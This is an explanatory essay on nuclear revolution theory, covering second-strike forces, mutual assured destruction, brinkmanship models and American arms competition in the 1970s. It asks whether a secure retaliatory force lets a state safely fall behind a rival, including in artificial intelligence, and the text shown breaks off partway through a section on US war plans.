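# Whether Secure Nuclear Forces Make Falling Behind Tolerable: The Nuclear Revolution Argument and the AI Race

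## Second-strike forces and relative gains

In the study of international politics, the theory of the nuclear revolution holds that once two states can each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, neither can win a war against the other. Its proponents conclude that it then matters much less which state has the larger army, the richer economy or the better technology. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the theory its fullest statement in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), with the Cold War in mind. The same reasoning now bears on whether a nuclear-armed state must fear for its survival if a rival pulls ahead in artificial intelligence.

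Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology competition with China at the White House, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that they expect AI to give a leading state large economic and military advantages, but not the power to dominate a rival that can still retaliate. If AI took away the ability to retaliate, the leading state might be able to coerce anyone. Winter-Levy pointed out that although the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on matters for which Russian leaders would risk nuclear escalation.

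### Falling behind before nuclear weapons

Before 1945 a weaker state had no such protection. If its neighbour grew faster, it had to expect the neighbour to spend some of its new wealth on armed forces, and then either to win a war or to extract concessions by threatening one. Jervis pointed out in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that at least one side in a conventional war can hope to gain more than it loses. He suggested that Soviet leaders might have thought even the Second World War worth the losses because victory brought them prestige and influence. Some conventional victories were also quick, such as Germany's in 1939–40 and Israel's in 1967.

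France's defeats in 1870 and 1940 show how little time a lagging state might have. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, recalled that French naval superiority over Prussia did not stop the French armies from collapsing within months in 1870, and that the combined British and French fleets could not prevent an even faster conquest in 1940. France was ahead at sea but behind in the kind of fighting that decided each war. Brodie also noted that Hitler took a good deal of territory by threat, without a battle, because the governments that might have opposed him dreaded another great war.

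Political scientists use the term *relative gains* for improvements in one state's position measured against a rival's. Suppose a trade agreement would make one country's economy 3 per cent larger and its rival's 5 per cent larger. Both would be richer, but the first would have lost ground to its rival. If the rival might one day attack, the first country has a reason to reject the agreement despite the benefit. The same fear can lead a state to consider preventive war, which means attacking a rising power while it is still weak enough to beat. The theory's proponents argue that states with secure nuclear forces have weaker incentives to do either. In *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of the recent debate, Avey (2023) summarises their reasoning that a slightly larger gain by one side no longer gives it an advantage it could use.

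### The basic terms

A state has a *secure second-strike capability* if it can absorb the strongest attack a rival can mount and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. In a *nuclear stalemate*, neither side can win a nuclear war, whatever the relative size of their arsenals. Under *mutual assured destruction*, or MAD, each of two states can destroy the other's society in a second strike.

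Jervis insisted that MAD was a fact and not a policy, though critics have often attacked it as a strategy. Three decades after Jervis's book appeared, Charles Glaser, a specialist in nuclear strategy, explained the difference in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable* on the book. MAD describes what each of two states could do to the other after being hit, so both can live under it without planning to bomb cities or to fire everything at once. Glaser adds that the theory applies in full only to pairs of states that are both in this condition. A small arsenal such as North Korea's may deter an American attack, but not everything Jervis wrote about the superpowers necessarily holds for Washington and Pyongyang.

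*Counterforce* attacks target the enemy's nuclear weapons and their control systems, not cities. The most ambitious kind is a *disarming first strike*, which is meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate. *Damage limitation* is the more modest aim of reducing, without eliminating, the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do. Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), identifies only two ways to limit damage in an all-out war, counterforce and defence of the population, and under MAD neither can reduce the damage to a level a government would accept.

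*Deterrence* is the use of threats to prevent an action, and *compellence* is the use of threats to force one. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev attempted compellence in late 1958 when he threatened West Berlin's western status, and the United States used deterrence when it threatened to fight for the city. Theorists generally expect compellence to be harder. But the labels depend on agreement about what the existing order is, and Avey cites the strategist Richard Betts's warning that what one side intends as an innocent deterrent may look to the other like an attempt at compulsion.

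### What makes a force survivable

The number of warheads that reach their targets in a retaliatory strike is roughly the size of the arsenal, multiplied by the share that survives the attack, the share of survivors that receives an order to launch, and the share of those that gets through the attacker's defences. If any of these shares is zero, no warheads reach their targets. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani lists ways to undermine a second strike that correspond to the three shares: destroying the weapons, disabling the networks that carry the order, and building better missile defences. Suppose that orders and defences pose no difficulty. A state with 10,000 warheads, of which 1 per cent survive, has 100 left, while a state with 200 warheads, of which three-quarters survive, has 150 left and is better protected.

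Glaser estimates, in Gavin's roundtable, that a modern society depends on somewhere between tens and a few hundred targets, counting its cities, industries and critical hubs. The United States and the Soviet Union each deployed about 10,000 strategic warheads. If 200 arriving warheads would be enough to destroy such a society, an attacker would have to stop 98 per cent of a force of 10,000, but only 80 per cent of a force of 1,000. Larger numbers therefore help, and a rich state can afford to add warheads, but they are a poor substitute for survivability. Austin Long, another contributor, quotes a declassified American intelligence review which found that the Soviet force of the late 1970s, with more than 7,000 strategic weapons, was highly vulnerable to a surprise attack.

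Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had made the general point in 1958. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND paper, he criticised officials who thought of deterrence as matching the enemy's bombers and rockets. One outdated atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. He argued that deterrence depends on the capability to "strike second", which even a large stock of weapons might not provide.

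Governments have found different ways to keep weapons alive, and most of the nuclear powers combine several.

- **Submarines** survive by hiding. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely, so that a hunter has to rely mainly on sound. Modern boats are so quiet, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, that they sometimes collide with one another. Britain keeps its entire nuclear force at sea.
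- **Mobile launchers** are large trucks that carry missiles along roads and shelter under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Russia and China both use them. American governments judged that voters would not put up with nuclear missiles on the highways.
- **Hardened silos** rely on strength. An attacker can learn where they are, so the concrete has to withstand anything but a very close hit, and each improvement in missile accuracy makes that harder.
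- **Bombers** are easy targets on the ground, but crews on alert can take off when a warning arrives, and a commander can still call them back.

The United States keeps nuclear weapons in silos, on submarines and on bombers, a combination known as the triad, because a technical advance that exposes one kind of force is unlikely to expose the others at the same time. None of these methods protects every country's forces equally well. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic.

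Weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. *Nuclear command and control* consists of the warning, decision and communication systems through which a state orders the use of nuclear weapons. In RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), Wohlstetter and his colleague Henry Rowen argued that this system must survive the attack it is meant to deter. In 1946, Brodie had already proposed giving the retaliatory force its own communications and letting its commander act alone once certain that atomic bombs were falling on the country, since the national leadership might by then be dead. The Soviet Union later deployed Perimetr, a partly automated system that, once activated by the leadership, could permit a launch under certain conditions without any further order. Both arrangements make retaliation more certain, but they weaken a safeguard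 against accidental war. Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted forces to wait for a positive signal before launching, and the more a government delegates or automates the decision, the less it can require that signal.

However, Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack, or even a belief that there was a good chance. Because an attacker has to be confident of finding nearly all of the defender's weapons, the defender only has to leave some doubt.

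### From 1946 to the AI debate

Brodie wrote when only the United States had the bomb, and he assumed that its monopoly would not last. He argued that the first task of American security policy was to guarantee the possibility of retaliation. Military establishments had existed to win wars, but in his view their chief purpose now had to be averting them. He also thought it would make relatively little difference if one side had more bombs than the other, an idea that the later theory built on.

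The condition he described took about two decades to develop. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 but for years lacked a force that was certain to survive an American attack. Long reads Jervis's book as placing the change between 1962 and 1972. In Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable* (2021), Jasen Castillo notes that Soviet forces began to approach parity with the American arsenal by the late 1960s, and that proponents of the theory date MAD from then. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences and so left each side exposed to the other's retaliation.

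The theory took shape in the 1980s out of a dispute over policy. American officials were looking for ways to fight a limited nuclear war, or even to win a general one. Jervis, whose work for the CIA had shown him official analyses he thought superficial, responded with *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* in 1984 and *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* in 1989. Kenneth Waltz and Glaser developed related arguments in the same period. The subject lost its urgency for some time after the Cold War ended.

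In four books published in 2020 and 2021, Francis Gavin, Brendan Rittenhouse Green, Mark Bell, and co-authors Keir Lieber and Daryl Press reopened the dispute by asking why nuclear-armed states had kept competing. All five accept that nuclear weapons make major war between the states that have them less likely. The argument reached AI policy in 2025, when Lalwani and Winter-Levy asked in *Foreign Affairs* whether AI might end mutual assured destruction.

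### Description, advice and safety

People who debate the theory often conflate three claims. The descriptive claim is that nuclear-armed states stop competing for advantage, and the prescriptive claim is that they ought to stop. The third is that a state that keeps a secure second-strike capability can fall behind in other respects without risking conquest or subjugation.

Replying to his reviewers in Gavin's roundtable, Jervis admitted that he had not kept description and advice apart and that there was a "significant tension" between them. He had felt the need to give advice because American policy was going against the theory. He had said little about this in the book, partly because he wanted to persuade, and dwelling on how thoroughly officials rejected the theory would not have helped.

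Later defenders emphasize the theory's advice to states over its predictions. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, takes the theory to mean that nuclear competition should wane, not that it will. Scott Sagan makes a similar point in Mahnken's roundtable and proposes testing the theory instead by whether the American pursuit of counterforce weapons raised the risk of accidental war. Even Green, a critic, thinks the theory mainly describes rational behaviour and only secondarily explains what governments did.

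This defence is fair, but evidence can still count against the theory, because the advice is good only if the claim about safety is true. If governments went on building weapons because of habit, lobbying and rivalry between military services, the description fails, but the claim about safety may still be sound. If they built because their retaliatory forces really were in danger, both the claim about safety and the advice are doubtful. An arms race looks much the same in either case, so testing the theory requires knowing why governments built. Jervis did not give up the description entirely. He argued that, whatever weapons they bought, Soviet and American leaders bargained and handled crises as people who believed that an all-out war would be a catastrophe.

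A state whose survival is safe might still lose an ally, a market or a dispute over a distant territory to a stronger rival, and its government may find such losses hard to bear. We can test all three claims against the record of nuclear-armed states that fell behind, or feared that they would, by examining what their governments did, whether restraint would have served them better, and how much their rivals took from them.

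## The argument step by step

The argument that a state with a secure second-strike capability can safely fall behind begins with the inference that neither side can win an all-out war. Because smaller fights may grow into one, neither can safely use a local military advantage against something the other cares about deeply. The outcome of a dispute therefore depends on which side will run the greater risk, usually the one defending what it already has. If all this holds, a state gains little security from more weapons, allies, territory or wealth, and loses little when a rival acquires them.

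### Why nobody wins

A country can win a war in two senses. It can end the war better off than it was before, or better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the fighting. Jervis observed in 1988 that Britain and France did not win the Second World War in the first sense but did in the second, because Nazi domination would have been worse. Neither side can win an all-out nuclear war in either sense, because both would end up worse off than before the war and worse off than if they had given up whatever was in dispute.

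The argument does not require the two sides to suffer equally. Harold Brown, then Secretary of the US Air Force, told a Senate committee in 1968 that the Soviet Union might not be deterred if it could recover from a war several times faster than the United States. Jervis called this thinking "remarkably apolitical" because it compares two ruined countries and leaves out what they were fighting for. A government that had lost half its cities would gain nothing it wanted just because its enemy had lost two-thirds.

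The speed of destruction also matters. In a long conventional war, a government can watch the costs mount and open negotiations before they become unbearable. Nuclear weapons could do their damage within days or even hours, so no leader can count on having time to bargain once the fighting starts.

### The price of war and relative gains

In the 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations disagreed about how much states care about relative gains. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed that states care mainly about their own absolute gains, and so expected a good deal of cooperation. Structural realists assumed that states watch their rivals' gains closely, and so expected conflict. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) used a simple game-theoretic model to show that the two schools did not need to assume different preferences, because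 the constraints on states in the model determine whether they worry about relative gains. Even a state that wants only to be better off itself will worry about them if a rival could use its gains to launch an attack that leaves the rival better off. The state stops worrying about them when fighting would be too destructive for the rival to benefit from attacking.

In a hypothetical example, states A and B each hold half of a region worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes the whole region, and each side suffers damage worth 10. With even odds, each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from a war. Each already holds 50, so neither has a reason to attack.

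Now suppose that A's economy grows faster than B's and A's chance of winning rises to 0.7. A can expect 60 from a war, and B only 20. A can credibly threaten to fight unless it gets at least 60, and B would be better off giving A up to 80 than fighting. B therefore stands to lose between 10 and 30 even if there is no war.

If a war would instead cost each side 1,000, the same growth has no such effect.

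| Cost of war to each side | A's chance of winning | What A expects from war | What B expects from war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 60 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | −950 | −950 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | −930 | −970 |

A state that held none of the region would still have 0, which is far better than −930, so neither side would start a war to change any division of the prize. A therefore cannot turn its better odds into a believable threat.

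B can use the same numbers to decide when to accept a trade agreement that favours A. Suppose the agreement is worth 3 to B but raises A's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.7. B should refuse if the losses from a war would be 10, because it would gain 3 from the agreement and then lose at least 10 in the bargaining that followed, but it can accept if the losses would be 1,000.

The losses from a war need not be close to 1,000. Once each side would lose more than 100, even the whole region is not worth fighting for, including to a state that is certain to win. But A itself must face such losses. If A's growth allowed it to destroy B's nuclear weapons before B could use them, A might again lose only 10 in a war while B lost 1,000. A could then threaten to fight, and B would rather hand over the entire region than risk a war. B's safety in the example therefore depends entirely on its ability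 to retaliate.

### Why a local advantage is hard to use

Few governments would destroy themselves over a border town, so a rival with better conventional forces might hope to make one small gain after another, confident that its victim would never answer a small attack with an all-out nuclear strike. Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, came close to accepting this reasoning in 1983, when he argued that strategic nuclear forces serve only to deter the other side from using its own.

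Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, replied that this would be right if nothing could pass from one level of violence to the next, but in practice events escape control. The economist Thomas Schelling called the resulting pressure "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can take a limited step, such as sending troops or a convoy, after which neither side can be sure of avoiding nuclear war. Few would believe a threat to start a nuclear war on purpose, but they can believe that a government would take this smaller step, because it will probably not lead to disaster. The step still frightens the other side because disaster remains possible.

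Both governments experienced this during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in two events that neither leader had chosen. An American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error, and President Kennedy remarked that somebody always fails to get the word. A local Soviet officer shot down another U-2 over Cuba against Moscow's wishes. According to Jervis, the shootdown convinced Kennedy that he could not let the crisis continue.

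Schelling had already applied the idea to West Berlin, which was about 100 miles inside communist territory. The West could not have held the city by conventional means. Gavin describes a memorandum by Schelling that Kennedy read in July 1961. It advised that if a fight for the city went badly, Kennedy should use any nuclear weapons to raise the risk for Soviet leaders, and that destroying the target would be incidental. Gavin sees an unsolved problem in this advice, because Soviet leaders might have mistaken a limited strike for the start of a general war, and a president who feared that might never have ordered the strike. Yet the city stayed in the western camp. Gavin also suspects that there would have been no crisis without nuclear weapons, because the United States would have been very unlikely to guarantee such an exposed city.

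Jervis concluded from such cases that a state cannot safely use a local advantage to drive a defender out of areas where the defender has deep interests. This also limits the stability–instability paradox, the idea that nuclear stalemate makes smaller conflicts safer to start, because they are safer only if they stay small. In Gavin's roundtable, Glaser accepts Jervis's central point because the chance of escalation is never zero. But he thinks Jervis went too far in the 1989 book when he called the ability to stop an attack at lower levels of violence neither necessary nor very helpful. Glaser thinks conventional defences, and even conventional superiority, may be more useful than Jervis allowed.

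### Resolve and the risk of disaster

If neither side can safely fight, they can still compete in taking risks. *Brinkmanship* is bargaining by raising the shared risk of an unintended nuclear war until one side gives way. The contest is decided by the *balance of resolve*, meaning which side cares more about the issue and will therefore run the greater risk. Waltz credits the phrase to the political scientist Glenn Snyder.

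Suppose a state values the stake at *v*, would lose *D* in a nuclear disaster, and faces a probability *r* that standing firm leads to that disaster. It gets nothing if it gives way, and *v* if it stands firm and the other side yields. Standing firm is then worth (1 − *r*)*v* − *rD*, which is positive when *r* is below *v*/(*v* + *D*).

Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster. A challenger who values the stake at 100 will stand firm up to a risk of 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. A defender who values it at 300 will hold out up to 300/1,300, or about 23 per cent. If the risk climbs in steps and both sides know these figures, the challenger will give way first, or will not start at all. Real governments do not know each other's limits, and the disaster may come before either reaches its own. Even if the challenger gave way at 9 per cent, both countries would already have run that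 risk of disaster.

The formula does not include the size of either side's army. Better weapons could help the challenger only by reducing *D*, through damage limitation. To match the defender's 23 per cent, the challenger would have to cut its own loss by two-thirds, from 1,000 to about 333. Glaser accordingly reads Jervis's book as suggesting that a state that remains highly vulnerable gains little bargaining power from being less vulnerable than its adversary.

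The argument still needs a reason to expect that the defender will usually have more at stake. Jervis gave three in his reply to the reviewers in Gavin's roundtable. The defender is likely to value what it holds more than the challenger values getting it. The challenger has to take the risks of starting the crisis. And nobody can tell where the challenger will stop if it gets a small concession, so the defender has reason to resist even minor changes. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, likewise expected people to fight harder to keep their own territory than an attacker would to annex it.

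This is a tendency, and it depends on the two sides agreeing about who holds what. When both claim the same land, each may see itself as the defender. Waltz allowed for this, writing that deterrence does not cover territory whose ownership is unclear or disputed. A state that wants others to believe its threats must therefore make moderate claims.

### What more power would add

It follows that a state can lag behind in military technology without losing its deterrent. Waltz compared missiles with battleships. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, the longer range and greater firepower of its guns made older battleships obsolete, because battleships had to fight one another. Missiles don't have to fight other missiles, so an old missile that can survive an attack and reach a city still deters the enemy after the enemy has built a better one. Waltz made an exception for a breakthrough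 in missile defence.

Waltz was just as dismissive of warhead numbers. In 1981, the United States had about 10,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 6,000, and he thought the Americans were no safer than they would have been with a different ratio. He thought second-strike forces have to be judged in absolute terms, because once a state can inflict unacceptable damage, it does not matter how much more its rival could inflict.

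Jervis, in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979), had made a similar case in the American debate between two schools of strategy. Supporters of *assured destruction* thought the United States needed only a reliable ability to destroy the enemy's cities after absorbing a first strike. Supporters of *flexible response* wanted forces suited to many kinds of limited nuclear use, because they doubted that anyone would believe a threat of mutual suicide. Jervis largely sided with the first school. He thought limited options could not remove the danger that any use of force might end in total destruction, and that deterrence came from this danger.

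Territory also loses some of its value. A country that relies on conventional defence may fight for a deep buffer in which to slow an invader. Waltz argued that deterrence removes the need for this buffer, and with it one of the main causes of war. Allies matter less too. Before 1945, a weak state could add a partner's army to its own. Waltz thought that nuclear forces cannot be combined this way, because no government will let another decide whether it commits suicide. A state whose ally defects loses help and influence, but its own warheads can still reach their targets.

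Waltz went further than Jervis in thinking that even poor and technically backward states could easily build forces good enough to deter a superpower. McNamara had once defined unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union as the loss of a fifth to a fourth of its population and at least half its industry. Waltz called such estimates absurdly high and suggested that a minor power might manage with ten real weapons and ten dummies, provided that others believed it had more. Like Brodie, he relied on the attacker's doubts about destroying every weapon. In 1962, the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not promise 100. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), Waltz later described the benefit as the possibility of "security at reasonable cost". *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a sceptical review in The National Interest, quotes his view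 that a minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one.

If Waltz is right, economic growth adds almost nothing to security beyond a low threshold. Glaser, more cautiously, expects MAD to last between economically and technically capable superpowers because each can respond to what the other builds. A state therefore has to keep paying to maintain the stalemate. Austin Long's *Variable MADness* (2025) traces the theory's confidence to Waltz's idea of *internal balancing*, in which a great power matches its rival by drawing on its own resources. A state whose economy can no longer support that effort may lose its second strike, and with it the security that made falling behind tolerable. So a state can fall behind in wealth and technology at little risk only while it can still afford a retaliatory force that would survive an attack. The cost of that force depends on what the rival can do,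 so a large enough lead in technology is harder to dismiss than a large lead in tanks.

Glaser adds that doubt about the future can start a competition even while the stalemate holds. A government has little reason to race if it expects missile defences to remain useless forever, but much more if it expects them to remain useless for only a decade or two. However, he does not think a threatened government has to respond by seeking the ability to disarm its rival, since it could spend the money on protecting its own weapons instead.

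Weapons may also have value as symbols. Nina Tannenwald, another contributor to Gavin's roundtable, recalls Jervis's account of American planners who saw no military use in superiority but wanted it anyway because they thought it impressed Soviet leaders. If the Soviets did believe that the side with more missiles would stand firm, having fewer could weaken the American bargaining position, even if the extra missiles would be useless in a war. Jervis saw that such beliefs sustain themselves. Even if he is right that falling behind is safe, either government may still believe otherwise.

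In the 1989 book, he listed what should follow if nuclear weapons have the effects the theory attributes to them. The superpowers would stay at peace and have few crises, and neither would push a bargaining advantage to the limit. States would find the status quo fairly easy to maintain. Political outcomes would have little to do with either the nuclear or the conventional balance. The safety of a lagging state depends most on this last prediction.

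### What deterrence leaves exposed

The formula for resolve also implies that nuclear forces protect a state's lesser interests less well than its survival. A state that would be conquered if it lost will accept a very high risk to prevent defeat, so an attacker has to expect resistance. But if a state values a distant market at only 5 and avoiding disaster at 1,000, it should give way once the risk of disaster exceeds about 0.5 per cent. A rival that values the market slightly more can take it. Often the rival will not need to threaten anyone, because it can win customers with better or cheaper goods, which a nuclear arsenal cannot prevent.

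Waltz distinguished the centre of world politics from its periphery. In the centre, both superpowers were careful. When Hungarians rebelled in October 1956, the United States assured Moscow that it would not interfere, and Soviet probes against Berlin were tentative and reversible. In South-East Asia, by contrast, the United States could fight a large war for years, because neither victory nor defeat would have changed the balance between the superpowers. This is reassuring for a state worried about survival, but a stronger rival can still contest many of its interests in the periphery.

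Allies fall between the two. *Extended deterrence* means using nuclear threats to protect another country. Waltz thought it works if the protector visibly regards the ally as vital and the danger comes from an outside attack, not from a revolution. He considered Western Europe's doubts about American protection understandable but exaggerated. Jervis listed less reassuring cases. Vietnam conquered Cambodia, an ally of China, and China attacked Vietnam, an ally of the Soviet Union. Chinese and Soviet troops also fought on their border, though on a very small scale. In 1973, Syria nearly drove Israel off the Golan Heights, and the Israeli government had no reason to be sure the Syrians would stop there.

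Even where no one expects a war, states still have to divide things they both want. A blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), gives the example of the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border, which confirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed by force in 1962. India got some goodwill, but China kept land that India wanted. Nuclear weapons can prevent a stronger state from turning such a gain into conquest, but they don't make the loser like the result.

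### Powell's second model

The simple formula gave conventional strength no role in a crisis. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, objected that earlier accounts of brinkmanship had reached this result largely by assuming it. In some real crises, leaders faced a trade-off between power and risk. A larger force is more likely to prevail on the ground, but sending it is also more likely to cause an escalation nobody wants.

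In Powell's modified model, the challenger chooses how much of its military power to use. The more likely the balance of resolve is to favour the defender, the less power the challenger uses. This partly vindicates Jervis, since resolve still restrains the stronger side, but it means that conventional strength affects how a crisis unfolds. The model also complicates the idea of stability. If each addition of force raises the nuclear risk by more, conflict at high levels of violence becomes less likely and conflict at low levels becomes more likely.

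The earlier arithmetic, although much cruder than Powell's model, can show why strength might matter. Suppose that a local battle will settle the dispute unless a nuclear disaster comes first. Each side should then multiply the value of the stake by its own chance of winning the battle. If the challenger has a 30 per cent chance and the defender 70, the challenger will accept a nuclear risk of about 3 per cent and the defender about 17 per cent. If the challenger's chance is 90 per cent, its limit rises to about 8 per cent and the defender's drops to about 3 per cent. The defender still cares three times as much about the stake, but it should give way first because it has so little chance of keeping it.

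A defender of Jervis would question whether the battle settles the dispute. A state losing on the ground can raise the nuclear risk further, as Schelling advised Kennedy to do over Berlin, and the stronger side has to expect that it might. The threat is most believable when the losing state's homeland is in danger. If the fight is over a distant island or ally, that state may well accept defeat.

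Recent work has taken up the same trade-off. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models states that can fight a conventional war over an asset, knowing that it may escalate by accident into a strategic nuclear exchange. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that threats of limited conventional success can coerce even a nuclear-armed adversary. For such a threat to work, the challenger needs a military option that can achieve its aim while keeping escalation within the limits it wants. If that is right, a lead in conventional technology is most useful when it lets a state win something limited quickly, without coming close to its rival's vital interests. The lagging state's survival would be as safe as before, but its rival could put pressure on more of its lesser interests.

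### Were nuclear weapons needed?

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), John Mueller accepted that the great powers had avoided war since 1945 but denied that nuclear weapons were the cause. He argued that people who had lived through the Second World War, which killed some 50 million, did not want another. The United States and the Soviet Union had both emerged from the war dominant in their own spheres and had little reason to fight for more. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over great wars. Both governments also believed that even a small conflict could grow into something intolerable, whether or not it became nuclear.

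Mueller also disputed the common claim that only the atomic bomb kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. He argued that even if the Soviets had overrun the region, they could not have stopped the United States from mobilising behind its oceans and wearing them down, as it had done to Japan after Pearl Harbor. American industrial production grew by 15 per cent a year during the war, and the United States sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 trucks and enough food to give every Soviet soldier over half a pound a day. Stalin knew what that economy could do, and Mueller thinks he would have feared it even without the bomb.

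In his reply, Jervis agreed that modernisation had lowered the gains from war, that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied, and that deterrence rarely needs a threat of near-total destruction. The United States had not tried to liberate Eastern Europe even when it alone had nuclear weapons. But he thought Mueller had underestimated the difference in scale between conventional and nuclear war. Most people in the defeated Axis countries survived the Second World War, and many later prospered, whereas a society might never recover from a nuclear war. Without nuclear weapons, states would also keep looking for ways to win without heavy losses, and one of them might think it had found a way. If the Soviets had driven American forces out of continental Europe, Washington might have made peace rather than fight another world war to return.

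In the worked example, a rival's growth is harmless if war would do more harm than the prize is worth. Mueller in effect thinks that conventional war between great powers had already reached that point by 1945. Jervis thinks it usually had, but that an attacker could persuade itself otherwise, as Germany did in 1939. Nobody can test this by rerunning the Cold War without nuclear weapons. Jervis has the stronger argument on one point, that an attacker can still imagine a quick victory in a conventional war but not in an all-out nuclear one.

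The dispute matters for a state that is falling behind. Mueller argues that American economic power helped deter Stalin. A state that relied on its industry to deter attack would have good reason to worry if a rival's industry overtook its own. If Jervis is right, such a state has less reason to worry, as long as its nuclear force can survive an attack.

### States that gamble anyway

Jervis thought that war remained possible even when both sides had a second-strike capability. A government may rationally start a war it expects to lose if it believes the alternative is worse. He added that people who find a situation intolerable feel strong psychological pressure to conclude that they can change it. He therefore rejected Waltz's expectation that the spread of nuclear weapons would reproduce the stability of the Cold War elsewhere. Two strongly dissatisfied states might not behave as Washington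 and Moscow had.

The formula for resolve assumed that giving way was a tolerable outcome with a value of zero. Suppose instead that a state's leaders regard the status quo as a loss of 500, perhaps because they expect it to bring down their regime. If success would still bring them 100 and disaster would still mean a loss of 1,000, they should accept any risk of disaster below 600/1,100, or about 55 per cent. With the same arsenals on both sides, their limit was 9 per cent when the status quo was merely disappointing.

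Japan's leaders made a gamble of this kind in 1941, against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons but was a much stronger industrial power. Mueller says they had to choose between a wider war and giving up an empire to which they were ideologically committed. According to Waltz, they could hope for success only if Germany defeated the Soviet Union and the Americans then tired of the war and accepted a compromise. He argues that Japan could still expect defeat to be distant and the damage limited, which no government could expect of a nuclear war. He also thought the stronger side would learn caution, because nobody wants to make a nuclear-armed state desperate.

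Jervis was less sure that fear would always be enough. Even two satisfied states may come into conflict through the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. He thought nuclear weapons ease this dilemma because neither state can see all-out war as a way to become secure. They do less to restrain a government that has already decided the status quo is intolerable, and the leaders of a declining power may reach that conclusion.

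## The United States in the 1970s: competition after parity

By 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads, and neither could expect to survive a war with the other intact. Green, who worked from declassified papers of the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations, found that American officials still spent the years from 1969 to 1979 looking for an advantage. They bought weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, planned for a protracted nuclear war, and negotiated limits that suited American strengths. If stalemate makes arms racing pointless, both governments had strong reason to slow down.

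Critics of the theory rely heavily on the 1970s because restraint should have been easy for the United States then. A government with a few dozen exposed missiles has obvious reasons to want more, but the United States already had thousands of warheads. If it also had good reasons to keep racing, a second-strike force may reduce competition less than Jervis and Waltz thought.

### Better missiles and limits on numbers

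In 1970 the US Air Force began deploying the Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three warheads that could each strike a different target. These warheads are called MIRVs, short for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles. The Navy followed in 1971 with Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile that could carry ten or more warheads.

MIRVs can let an attacker destroy more missiles than it uses. When every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses at least one missile for each missile it destroys, and more if some warheads miss. If each missile instead has three warheads, and the attacker needs two to be confident of destroying a silo, a hundred missiles can attack 150 silos. The warheads must also land very close to their targets, and American engineers kept making them more accurate. In Mahnken's roundtable, Green says that the largest gains in American counterforce came from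 this steady improvement and from quieter submarines, not from any dramatic breakthrough.

Meanwhile, the two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years, at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted inferiority in launcher numbers, but the agreement did not limit MIRVs, and Castillo notes in the roundtable that the Nixon administration signed it knowing that the United States was ahead in them.

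By the mid-1970s, the Soviets were putting MIRVs on their own land-based missiles, which were heavier than the American ones, and officials in Washington began to fear that they had made a bad bargain. In November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The SALT II treaty of June 1979 kept the limit on MIRVs and would have lowered the total to 2,250, but the Senate never ratified it. In 1979, President Carter also approved development of the MX, a land-based missile designed to carry ten accurate warheads.

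SALT achieved little beyond very high ceilings, although a far-reaching agreement should have been easy if neither side had anything to gain from more weapons. Green thinks this was because American officials were using the talks to compete. They expected to lose a race in numbers and win one in technology, so they sought limits on numbers and kept their freedom to build MIRVs and cruise missiles. According to Avey, Green also shows that all three presidents used the talks to hold off domestic pressure to cut back. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) traces how American negotiators later used the idea of "strategic stability" to tip the balance against Moscow in the talks that led to the START I treaty of 1991.

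### War plans from 1974 to 1980

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, was the American plan for fighting a nuclear war. The Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, a government review from 1973, lists five options in the plan, the smallest of which used 2,500 warheads. Regional commanders had contingency plans for smaller strikes but no national policy on their purpose.

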